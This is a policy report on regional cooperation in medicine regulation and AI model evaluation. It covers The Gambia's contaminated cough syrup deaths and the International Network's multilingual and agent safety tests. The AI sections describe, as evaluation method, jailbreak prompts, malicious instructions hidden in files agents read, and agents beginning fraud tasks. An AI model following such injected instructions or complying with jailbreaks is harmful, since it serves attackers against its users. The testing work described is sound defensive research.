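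A regulator must also be allowed to keep the fees it collects. In Roth and colleagues' survey of 14 authorities, Papua New Guinea's authority returned its fees to the treasury, while Laos's depended on government funds and donors. Even when agencies keep their fees, the income often doesn't cover their work, which can leave too little for checking products already on sale. Relying on fees may make this worse, because companies pay to have applications processed, but testing suspicious tablets brings in no application fees.

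### Training people who then leave

Training helps a regulator only while the trained people stay. The regulators in Burundi and Zimbabwe have both struggled to keep trained staff, even though Zimbabwe's has a secure income. An agency like Tanzania's, with fewer than two staff per million people, cannot easily replace an experienced inspector.

A good quality system limits the damage when staff leave, because their replacements can follow the procedures they wrote down. WHO also puts more than 40% of its training investment into learning on the job, and it has trained 278 assessors from national regulators whom other countries can call on. South Africa offers some evidence that gains can last. SAHPRA (2026), the country's regulator, reported that WHO had reassessed its vaccine work and confirmed the level it first reached in 2022. Four years is a fairly short test, though, and South Africa's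 government pays a far larger share of its regulator's costs than most governments do.

The number of people trained does not show how typical these cases are. WHO's courses reached 1,978 people in 2025, not counting online learners, but that figure does not show how many went on to do better work or were still in the same job a year later. *Capacity building in medicines development and regulation in Africa* calls for validated ways to measure whether training works and whether its effects last. WHO introduced a monitoring framework in 2025, but so far it has mostly tracked who attended the courses and whether they were satisfied.

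## Drug-safety reporting and the contaminated cough syrups

Prequalification, joint review and factory inspection mostly check a medicine before patients take it, while pharmacovigilance tracks its effects afterwards. Countries have pooled this work since 1968, when WHO set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring. It did so after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took while pregnant, caused severe birth defects in several countries.

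### From the clinic to Uppsala and back

Nurses, patients and drug companies can report suspected harm from a medicine to the national pharmacovigilance centre. Staff there review each report and send it to VigiBase, WHO's global database, as *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* describes. Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation, runs the database. According to its *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, a member country must have a national centre and send in reports regularly, and in return it gets expertise and software.

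Analysts then search the pooled reports for signals, meaning combinations of a drug and a reaction that turn up more often than expected. One common test, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction by the share among reports on all other drugs. If 20 of 1,000 reports on a painkiller mention kidney failure, and 1% of reports on other drugs do, the ratio is 2. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) applied this test to VigiBase and three national databases, counting a signal when there were at least five reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval was above 1.

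A signal is a reason to investigate, not proof that the drug caused the harm. National regulators can use VigiBase to check whether other countries have seen the same problem. WHO also sends warnings back through a newsletter on safety findings and regulators' actions.

This method works well for drugs that are harmful wherever people take them, but it is poor at finding a bad batch of a safe drug. Suppose VigiBase held 200,000 reports on paracetamol and 1% of them mentioned kidney injury. Seventy more kidney-injury reports from one country would raise that share to only 1.03%, which nobody would notice, but they would stand out in that country's own files.

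WHO has a separate channel for bad batches, the Global Surveillance and Monitoring System. When a government reports a substandard or fake product, WHO staff look for matching reports from elsewhere, and WHO can issue a public alert. Pulitzer Center's *How the WHO Leaves Poor Countries Exposed to Dangerous Indian Drugs* (2025) reports that the system has seven permanent staff.

### Joining and reporting

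Almost every country has joined the monitoring programme. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre supports more than 180 member countries and regions, and *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database, counts reports from over 160 countries. Associate members probably account for part of the difference. WHO has accepted their applications, but they do not yet meet all the reporting requirements.

VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, and very few came from poor regions. Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded reports on COVID-19 vaccines and found that 43.7% of the rest came from the Americas, 26.7% from Europe, 4.1% from WHO's South-East Asia region, and 1.6% from the African region, which has roughly a seventh of the world's people.

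Those shares are by region, not income. The closest figure for poor countries comes from a master's thesis. *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dhakal, 2025) sorted full members into four groups by an inequality-adjusted index of health, education and income. Its counts for 2010 to 2022 add up to about 23.4 million reports, of which the lowest group sent 3.6% and the highest 78%. The lowest group includes more countries than the World Bank's low-income category, so the low-income share is presumably smaller.

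Too few people in the lowest-income countries report at all, but the reports they send are often better documented than those from the highest-income countries. About 44% of reports from the lowest-income group scored low for completeness, compared with 82% from the highest. Doctors and pharmacists wrote two-thirds of the lowest-income group's reports, while consumers wrote nearly half of the highest-income group's.

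### Seventy-one days in The Gambia

On 21 June 2022, Atlantic Pharmaceuticals imported into The Gambia four children's syrups for coughs, colds and nausea, made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals in the Indian state of Haryana. The syrups contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic solvents that some manufacturers substitute for glycerine because they are cheaper. Regulators had known about the danger for decades. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* counts at least 15 major outbreaks of diethylene glycol poisoning since 107 people died in the United States in 1937.

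Vivian Uzoamaka Muoneke, a children's kidney specialist at The Gambia's only teaching hospital, noticed the cases within weeks. The dates below come from *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023), a joint account by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Gambian health ministry.

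| Date in 2022 | Event | Days after the doctor's warning |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July | The doctor warns the health ministry | 0 |
| 12 August | The ministry has counted 37 cases and 30 deaths | 17 |
| 23 August | The ministry asks CDC for help | 28 |
| 7 September | The ministry advises against all paracetamol syrups | 43 |
| 16 September | It advises against promethazine syrups, and the CDC team arrives | 52 |
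| 29 September | The count reaches 78 cases and 66 deaths | 65 |
| 4 October | The ministry suspends imports from Maiden | 70 |
| 5 October | WHO issues a worldwide alert | 71 |

Dr Muoneke took her warning to the ministry's disease-control unit rather than a drug-safety centre. The ministry could not easily judge how unusual the cases were, because nobody in the country routinely counted kidney injuries. Ebrima Sagnia, whose three-year-old son died on 13 September, told the Pulitzer Center that officials first denied the problem and then blamed flood water.

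A later study contradicted the flood theory. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) compared 63 sick children with 258 healthy ones from the same villages. Only 10% of the sick children lived in flooded areas, compared with 23% of the healthy ones. However, 37 of the 63 sick children had taken one of the four syrups, compared with 16 of the 258 healthy ones. After adjustment, taking a syrup was still associated with higher odds of illness, but the odds ratio of 1.76 was much weaker than the raw counts suggest.

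The weeks of delay probably led to more deaths. The ministry's count of deaths rose by 36 between 12 August and 29 September. Bastani and colleagues found a median of five days from a child's first symptoms to kidney failure, and about six more to death. So most of these 36 children probably fell ill after the doctor's warning, though the ministry may have learned of some deaths late.

The Gambia had no laboratory that could test the syrups. Samples went first to Senegal and Ghana, then to France and Switzerland, according to the Pulitzer Center. Tests on 23 samples found the solvents in Maiden's four products. Parents could do little to narrow the search. Investigators interviewed 26 families about medicines, and only 14 could name the maker of even one that their child had taken.

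The government banned the sale of paracetamol and promethazine syrups between 10 and 16 September, before it had the full results. A parliamentary panel found that cases then fell sharply, as The Hindu reported. After WHO's alert, the ministry and several aid agencies went from house to house collecting the remaining bottles. A presidential task force later put the death toll at 70.

### The alert and India's reply

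Since the local bans came nearly three weeks before WHO's alert, the alert mainly helped other countries. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* (2022) named the four products and their manufacturer. Within five days, South Africa's regulator had told the public that none of the products was registered there (SAHPRA, 2022). A week after the alert, Pakistan's regulator did the same in *WHO Global Alert on Contaminated Pediatrics Cough Syrups Identified In Gambia-West Africa* (DRAP, 2022), and also told companies to control the two solvents if they used glycerine. Regulators now knew what to look for, and five of WHO's eight alerts on medical products in 2023 concerned the same kind of contamination.

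India disputed the finding. Its drugs controller general, V.G. Somani, wrote to WHO on 13 December that the syrups had met specifications in Indian tests, The Point (2022) reported. The Indian laboratory had tested "control samples", bottles that a manufacturer keeps from each batch in case of an investigation, according to The Wire. The two sides had therefore tested different bottles. Indian officials later began investigating a complaint that Haryana's drug controller took a bribe to help switch the samples. He and Maiden's founder denied it, and the inquiry was still open in March 2025.

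India's health ministry also argued that an importing country usually tests medicines before releasing them. This was formally a fair point, since a country that relies on another regulator's work remains responsible for its own decisions. But The Gambia had no means of doing such tests.

India tightened its controls. It suspended Maiden's licences, cancelled those of 18 other companies in March 2023, and required exporters to have cough syrups tested before shipment. By October 2024, officials had found 128 substandard products among more than 2,000 tested.

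Africanews (2023) reported that The Gambia permanently revoked the importer's licence and dismissed two heads of its Medicines Control Agency. From July 2023 the country required every medicine from India to be tested before shipment, a broader rule than India's own. The task force also called for a national testing laboratory. Gambian law already required one, as Jaw (2023) noted in *Gov't urged to establish medical quality control lab*. Malagen's *AKI Tragedy Exposed*, a Gambian investigation published after the task force reported, found that thousands of the banned products were still unaccounted for.

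The country could hardly stop buying from India. In November 2024, Indian factories made 1,139 of the 1,803 products on its register.

### Later deaths

Similar syrups from other Indian companies killed 20 children in Uzbekistan and 12 in Cameroon, by the Pulitzer Center's count. Inspectors also found contaminated Indian syrups in Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Iraq. In Indonesia, investigators linked a syrup containing ethylene glycol to more than 200 children's deaths in 2022.

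India had another case in the autumn of 2025, when children in the state of Madhya Pradesh died after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup that contained diethylene glycol. Tomas (2025), in *India Mourns as 14 Children Fall Victim to Toxic Cough Syrup*, reported 14 deaths in early October. By the following year the toll had reached 26, according to Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026). India's rule on testing before shipment covered exports, so it did not protect children who took a syrup sold in India.

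In June 2026 the government made cough syrups available only on prescription (Deccan Chronicle, *Cough Syrups To Be Available Only With Doctor's Prescription*, 2026). That may reduce how many children take them, but it does not prevent solvents from contaminating them. One of the people in custody over the Coldrif deaths is a paediatrician accused of continuing to prescribe the syrup. In *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability*, Goyal and Raju (2026) investigated three Indian companies and described a pattern of slow accountability and legal loopholes.

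### Leaning on the exporter's certificate

WHO's 1969 certification scheme gives importing countries a formal way to rely on the exporting country's regulator. A manufacturer asks its own regulator for a Certificate of Pharmaceutical Product, which states whether the regulator has licensed the medicine at home and whether the factory meets good manufacturing practice. An official in the importing country can then read the certificate instead of travelling to inspect the factory.

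The certificate's value depends on how often the exporter's regulator refuses to certify bad syrups. About 6% of the syrup samples in India's new export tests failed, though not every failed sample was poisonous. Suppose six in every 100 syrups are bad. If the regulator refuses certificates to nine in ten of the bad ones, only about 0.6% of certified syrups will be bad. If it refuses only one in ten, about 5.4% will be bad, and the importer will have learned almost nothing from the certificate.

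The Gambian task force found that Maiden had a good manufacturing practice certificate from India's national regulator, but that the certificate did not cover these syrups. According to a preliminary inquiry reported by DW, the company had made them only for export to The Gambia, so no patients in India were at risk from them. At least four Indian states had raised concerns about the quality of Maiden's syrups over the previous decade, a history that a certificate does not show.

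Nobody in The Gambia checked the paperwork properly either. The law required the country's medicines agency to register medicines, which means examining evidence of their safety and quality. The agency "listed" them instead, recording the product and supplier in case of a recall. Its director of registration blamed a lack of capacity. Another problem was that at least five of the agency's staff also worked as supervising pharmacists for drug companies.

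Richer importers can inspect factories themselves instead of trusting the certificate. The FDA has offices in Delhi and Mumbai, and in 2019 it found 83% of the Indian factories it inspected acceptable, compared with 93% in the United States. Poorer countries could make some use of WHO's grading of national regulators, but WHO has assessed only India's regulation of vaccines, and India has not applied for an assessment of its regulation of medicines. WHO prequalification, the other independent check, does not cover cough syrups.

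Uganda's drug register suggests how much of a country's supply can depend on such certificates. *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda* (Brhlikova, Maigetter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the register listed 3,130 products in November 2012. Of these, 2,992 (96%) were imports, and 1,799 of the imports (60%) came from India. Only about a fifth of the registered products came from countries with a well-established regulator or a factory inspectorate in PIC/S.

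At that time Uganda sent inspectors to every manufacturer, wherever it was. It now reviews documents instead for factories in countries with well-established regulators. Brhlikova and colleagues estimate that this change would have cut the 2012 workload by at most 20%. For most other products, Uganda still had to inspect factories itself or share inspections with its neighbours, unless it was willing to trust the exporter. Even the 20% overstates what it could safely have skipped, because the trusted group included Indonesia.

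### Work that stays at home

WHO's guidance on reliance argues that an authority should use the time it saves on assessments for work that no foreign agency can do for it, such as tracking harm and checking medicines already on sale. For example, European assessors will not buy bottles from Kampala's pharmacies to test.

Countries can share parts of this work, and *WHO Good Reliance Practices* (Azatyan, 2020) gives several examples. Regulators in a region can jointly review the safety updates that companies submit, or use the European Medicines Agency's plan for managing a drug's known risks. Small Caribbean states send their reports to VigiBase through a regional body. These arrangements help with analysis, but someone local must first notice and record the harm, whether it is a poisoning or an AI incident. Someone local must also remove the product from sale.

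In 2024 a routine test in Nigeria found high levels of diethylene glycol in a batch of children's syrup made by Johnson & Johnson. The Nigerian regulator recalled the batch, and Kenya, South Africa, Tanzania, Rwanda and Zimbabwe then issued their own recalls. Market surveillance in one country allowed six to act on a laboratory test rather than wait for reports of sick children.

WHO is right about which jobs are local, but it probably overestimates how many staff reliance will free to do them. Uganda could have saved at most a fifth of its inspection work, and it already had too few people to check medicines at the border. The Gambia's agency would have saved no time, because it was not assessing medicines. Reliance might have let it start registering products properly, but only those that a trustworthy authority had already assessed.

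### Where reporting rose

Reporting can grow quickly. The Egyptian Drug Authority recorded 13,012 reports of suspected harm from drugs in 2021 and 39,767 in 2025, about three times as many. Those totals do not show why reporting increased. Hospitals may have become more diligent, companies may have faced stricter duties, or the authority may have made it easier to file a report.

The same uncertainty applies worldwide. About 40% of the reports in VigiBase have arrived since 2021. Panajotovikj and Mestres suggest that legal requirements, electronic reporting, greater patient involvement and the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns all contributed, but they did not measure each one's effect.

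A reporting system's design seems to influence who uses it. In Japan, where the rules rely mainly on health professionals, physicians file 70.5% of reports and consumers 7.4%. In the main American database, consumers file more than half. National wealth and education matter too, but in Dhakal's analysis the development index accounted for only 46% of the variation in countries' reporting rates. Policy could explain some of the rest, as could other national characteristics.

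WHO and the Uppsala centre are trying to make reporting easier. In 2025 they trained more than 50 people in Uganda and more than 60 in Eritrea to use VigiMobile, a phone application for reporting harm. It is to replace paper forms in Eritrea, and WHO expects it to make reports faster and more accurate. The change can best be judged by comparing how many reports each country sends, and from how many clinics, before and after it. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, passed a resolution asking governments to strengthen their safety monitoring and encouraging digital tools of this kind.

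More reports might not have saved the Gambian children. Dr Muoneke raised the alarm five weeks after the syrups arrived, and the ministry took another six weeks to issue its first public warning.

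## Joint AI tests by government institutes and the training of new evaluators

Most governments would need outside help to test an advanced AI model, just as The Gambia needed foreign laboratories to test its cough syrups. The International Network, founded in November 2024, is the most visible group in which government institutes test models together. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya (the only African member), Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

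The members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name fits the Network's earlier work, since the members ran its three published joint tests mainly to improve their methods. Unlike East Africa's joint medicine reviews, these tests end in a report without a recommendation that national authorities can act on.

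### A scoring error in the 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, 6.5 points below the American score, although the two teams used the same eight examples.

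The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the differences to output parsing, the code that picks the final answer out of the model's text, and to the limit on how much the model could write. A parser that picks the wrong number turns a correct solution into a mistake, and a model that runs out of space halfway through a calculation never gives its answer. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, only 0.2 points below the American one, so nearly all of the original gap came from the testers' code.

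| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The reading-comprehension benchmark includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. Its F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so a model needs high precision and high recall to score well. The American and British results differed by 9.4 points, and this time there was no bug. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The British and Singaporean teams both gave basic instructions, but Singapore included four examples and the British team included none. The American figure is probably closer to the model's best performance, and the British one may be closer to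 what a casual user would get.

A regulator that receives a score from abroad also needs the prompts, code and logs, because it cannot tell a bug from a deliberate choice by the score alone. The pilot supports joint testing because Singapore's institute, though one of the more experienced, might have had no reason to doubt the 89.9% figure if it had worked alone.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had written all the examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

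### The same questions in ten languages

The second test, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, examined whether a model's safeguards work outside English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gave a first account in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results. The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They translated the prompts into up to nine other languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Singapore ran all the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Native speakers at the institutes judged the responses,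 and a third AI model also graded them for comparison.

The human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the responses to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

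The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common problem was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The AI grader often accepted the warning and missed the harmful information that followed.

Translation could also make a question meaningless. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. A national institute that borrows a foreign test has to check for questions that don't make sense locally.

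The test took a lot of human labour, and even the richer members had to bring in outside help. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Australia used researchers from five other organisations. Most languages still had few graders, and the published results come from a single run in each language.

### Agents and Kenya's fraud tasks

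The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using software tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led one of its two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

For the first strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that the agents could not cause real harm. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent would read. The rest were vague or risky in a way the user might not have noticed. An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused, but it failed a harmless task if it refused or, in some cases,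 could not use the tools.

The larger, closed model passed an average of about 46% of tasks across the languages (range 33% to 57%), and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23% (range 14% to 35%). These results are worrying, but the agents did not behave dangerously in every task they failed. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out.

Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. The Canadian institute found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but failed to finish it because they could not use the translated tools. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A good safety result in a poorly supported language may therefore not hold for the next model.

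With 156 tasks, chance alone makes each figure uncertain. If an agent passes 46% of them, the standard error is

√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

The usual 95% range runs from about 38% to 54%. The closed model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a difference of 9.7 points. If the results are treated as two independent samples, the difference would have to be about 11 points to be clearly more than chance. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, because the institutes used the same tasks in both languages. But they ran each test only once, and the same agent may behave differently on a second attempt.

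Two AI models graded the agents alongside the human graders. One disagreed with them on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the AI graders classed the request as harmless. An institute that skipped human grading would get its least reliable results in some of the languages that other evaluators are least likely to cover.

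Most of the tasks came from seven public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. Kenya's tasks mentioned the phone company Safaricom and its mobile-money service, M-Pesa, which Singapore's translators replaced with Airtel and Airtel Money in the Hindi version. Ten tasks are too few to measure an agent's resistance to Kenyan fraud, but they added a local risk to a test that the other members also used.

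Some findings from the cybersecurity strand could save a small institute money. Doubling an agent's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the pieces of text it processes) added almost no successes, and repeating each task ten times instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty. But Seah and colleagues warn that a tight token budget could hide a stronger model's abilities. The agents also encountered faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers' setup may again have caused some of the apparent weakness.

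### Who ran the models

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record what each institute had done. This record bears on whether Kenya learned to run an evaluation itself.

| Joint test | Institutes that ran models | Kenya's recorded part |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None; the report names only the leaders |
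| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Graded and analysed the Kiswahili responses |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom, Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office | Wrote the fraud tasks, translated and graded in Kiswahili, helped analyse the cybersecurity results |

Kenya progressed from grading answers to writing tasks in five months, but Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method. Four institutes outside the leading group contributed substantially to the design of the third test. Of the four, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

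There is no record of Canada running one in any of the three tests either, so national income can't fully explain how the work was divided. Kenya and Canada may have agreed to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues also caution that the reports may leave out some of the work participants did. Still, the pattern resembles East Africa's medicine reviews, where the larger authorities take the difficult applications. Dividing the work this way gets a test done sooner, but the smaller partner doesn't get practice at the hardest part.

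Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025. The models in all three tests are now old, so their scores are of little use for judging the models people use in December 2026. The methods are more likely to stay useful, and the Network has since turned some of them into a guide.

### The July 2026 guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a guide for evaluators other than the model's developer. It covers tests in which software or another AI model grades the answers, because new evaluators will probably start with these. The main steps are:

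1. Decide why the evaluation is needed and define exactly what ability it should measure.
2. Choose an existing benchmark that measures that ability. Check that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model saw the questions during training.
3. Write down the procedure, including the questions, the prompts, the settings and the scoring.
4. Try out different prompts and settings on one set of questions, then calculate the final score on another set.
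5. Start with small runs, and keep full logs along with the exact versions of the model and the code.
6. Read the transcripts for bugs, cheating, refusals and signs that the model knows it is being tested. Report the uncertainty with the result.

The fourth step is elicitation, which uses up many of the available questions. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. If the institutes had divided the 156 agent tasks that way, they would have had 31 to 47 left for scoring, and the standard error would have roughly doubled to between 7 and 9 points. Evaluators with very large question sets can tune on a smaller share. A new institute with a small set of questions in its own language has a harder choice, because each question it uses for tuning leaves fewer for scoring and makes the final score less precise.

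The guide does not cover agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, tests that need expert judges, or studies of how much a model helps someone do harm. It also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do. It gives no instructions for building a new test or interpreting a result, so an official could follow every step correctly, get a score of 46%, and still not know whether to warn the public. The Network refers readers to other publications for some of these subjects, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for further guidance.

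Poorly funded evaluators also get little help in deciding what to skip. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. In a separate post, France's institute suggests that evaluators first establish what decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and go further only if it finds something. This is sensible, but a regulator with no power over the developer may have few decisions that a score could change.

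### Free software and a consumer computer

A new institute can use free testing software instead of writing its own. Inspect, which the British institute developed, and Moonshot, from Singapore, send questions to a model, handle errors and record the answers. Both include many public benchmarks. The Network recommends them because evaluators who write everything themselves make more mistakes and produce work that is harder for others to check. Singapore also put the prompts and scoring measures from the language test on Moonshot for anyone to use.

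Hardware need not be a barrier to a simple test either. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open-weight model in about two hours on a consumer computer with 24 gigabytes of memory. The test used 75 harmful requests in English and their translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the model's English responses were unsafe, but 35 of its 375 responses in the other languages (9.3%) were. However, a small AI model did all the grading, and the Network's tests suggest that such graders are least reliable in languages like these. Testing the most capable open-weight models would also require much bigger machines.

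The software therefore meets only some of an institute's testing needs. The institute still needs people who can find an error like Singapore's, native speakers who can check the AI grader, and enough computing power to repeat a test when a developer updates a model. It also needs access to closed models on terms that last longer than one project.

Adan and colleagues looked for these conditions in twelve African evaluation projects and found that all twelve depended on temporary resources. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, relied on credits from two technology providers. IrokoBench, another language benchmark, relied on five short-term sources. African researchers designed both, but a provider could have stopped either project. Only two projects controlled both the design and the computing. One, a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed about 20 hours of processor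 time and paid for it with a foundation grant. The other, a South African study of language models, used university hardware and some rented capacity, with no outside funding. A narrow test can evidently be run independently at low cost. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record of it having its own dedicated computing.

### Training and what it has produced

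Foreign aid pays for some evaluation work in poorer countries. Between 2022 and 2026, the German development agency GIZ worked with Eticas, an auditing organisation, to assess thirteen AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), published by Eticas, reports that these light assessments found fixable risks in every system. In Uganda, the assessors reviewed a system that estimates coffee yields from photographs. They advised its team to balance men and women in the training data and to remove farmers' identities before releasing any records. Local developers took part throughout, and the method is free for others to use. But teams that made the changes earned no certificate or advantage in winning contracts, so whether they followed through depended on their goodwill and money.

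Singapore organised a much larger exercise in November and December 2024. More than 350 people from nine countries tried to get biased answers from four models in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that the participants elicited more than 1,000 stereotypes.

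Kenya, The Gambia, the UN Foundation (a charity that supports the UN's work) and the research organisation IDinsight helped to host a roundtable on evaluation in Geneva in 2026, alongside the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) reports that officials wanted criteria for judging the systems they buy. IDinsight presented a playbook, written with two partners, for testing whether an AI tool helps the people who use a particular service.

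The German and Singaporean figures measure how many systems or people took part and how many faults they found. They don't show whether the participants could later run an evaluation without help, and WHO's counts of trained regulators have the same weakness. Kenya's move from grading to writing tasks is better evidence of growing skill, though it concerns one small team. A more useful measure, which the pilot came very close to by accident, would be to give a newly trained team an unfamiliar model and compare the team's score and logs with those of an experienced institute.

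### Whose risks the institutes test

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that more training of this kind would not address the largest problem. In their view, the new institutes focus on the dangers of the most advanced models, while governments in poorer countries already use much simpler systems to make decisions about people's lives. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector. Yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 independent evaluations of systems in use published in the past ten years across Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean.

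The most striking example is a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. Its makers advertised a score of 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranks children by risk. But the system predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, rather than harm itself. About 3 in 1,000 children enter such a programme, and the system identified 73% of them at the threshold it uses.

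Suppose the system scores 100,000 children and flags the top 5%, as its rules suggest. About 300 would be separated from their families. The 5,000 flagged children would include roughly 219 of those 300, and the system would miss the other 81. A social worker who trusted the 0.94 might easily overlook them. Eticas delivered its audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published the report.

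None of the Network's tests would have found this problem, because finding it took access to government records and knowledge of how the child-protection agency worked, which benchmarks don't provide. Discussions about governing language models also take place mostly in richer countries and in meetings led by states or companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All*.

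Galdon Clavell and Magaard go too far when they describe the institutes as concerned only with dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and election interference. The second joint test covered privacy and ordinary crime, and the third covered fraud. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also records the Network members' agreement that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. Eticas sells or seeks funding for the kind of audit that Galdon Clavell and Magaard want more of, although this does not make their count wrong.

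If a model helped somebody carry out a major cyberattack or spread a disease, the victims could be anywhere, and poorer countries with weak hospitals and few security specialists might suffer most. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, accept that the most advanced models pose risks to everybody. They want African researchers to help set priorities, and they add dangers they think global discussions neglect, including election deepfakes, lost jobs and dependence on foreign companies.

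The two kinds of testing share some skills. An evaluator who can write a realistic Kiswahili fraud task could also test a ministry's chatbot. Testing a child-welfare score uses fewer of the same skills, because it requires statistics and access to case files. A country with few evaluators will have to choose between the two kinds. If other countries are testing the advanced models and publishing their results, it seems reasonable to start with the systems that already affect its citizens.

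### Proposals for an African institute

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly safety forum under the African Union. They found that only 26.8% of the African states they measured had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They write that no African country has a dedicated institute, although Kenya was already a member of the Network. Adan and Wiaterek are among the co-authors, so this proposal and the study of Kenya's role come from overlapping groups of researchers.

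A continental institute could bring together specialists whom no single country could afford, and test a widely used model once for many governments. But it could take years to set up. The African Medicines Agency was still recruiting staff almost seven years after the African Union adopted its treaty. A new AI institute could start sooner as a small technical team without legal powers, but governments would then be free to ignore its findings.

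It would also need more independence than Kenya had in the joint tests. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and computing power, lead at least one part of the test, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools afterwards. They also want the organisers to check AI graders in each language. Most of these changes would require the richer members to give up some time and control, but not much money. The main expense would be providing computing power beyond a single test.

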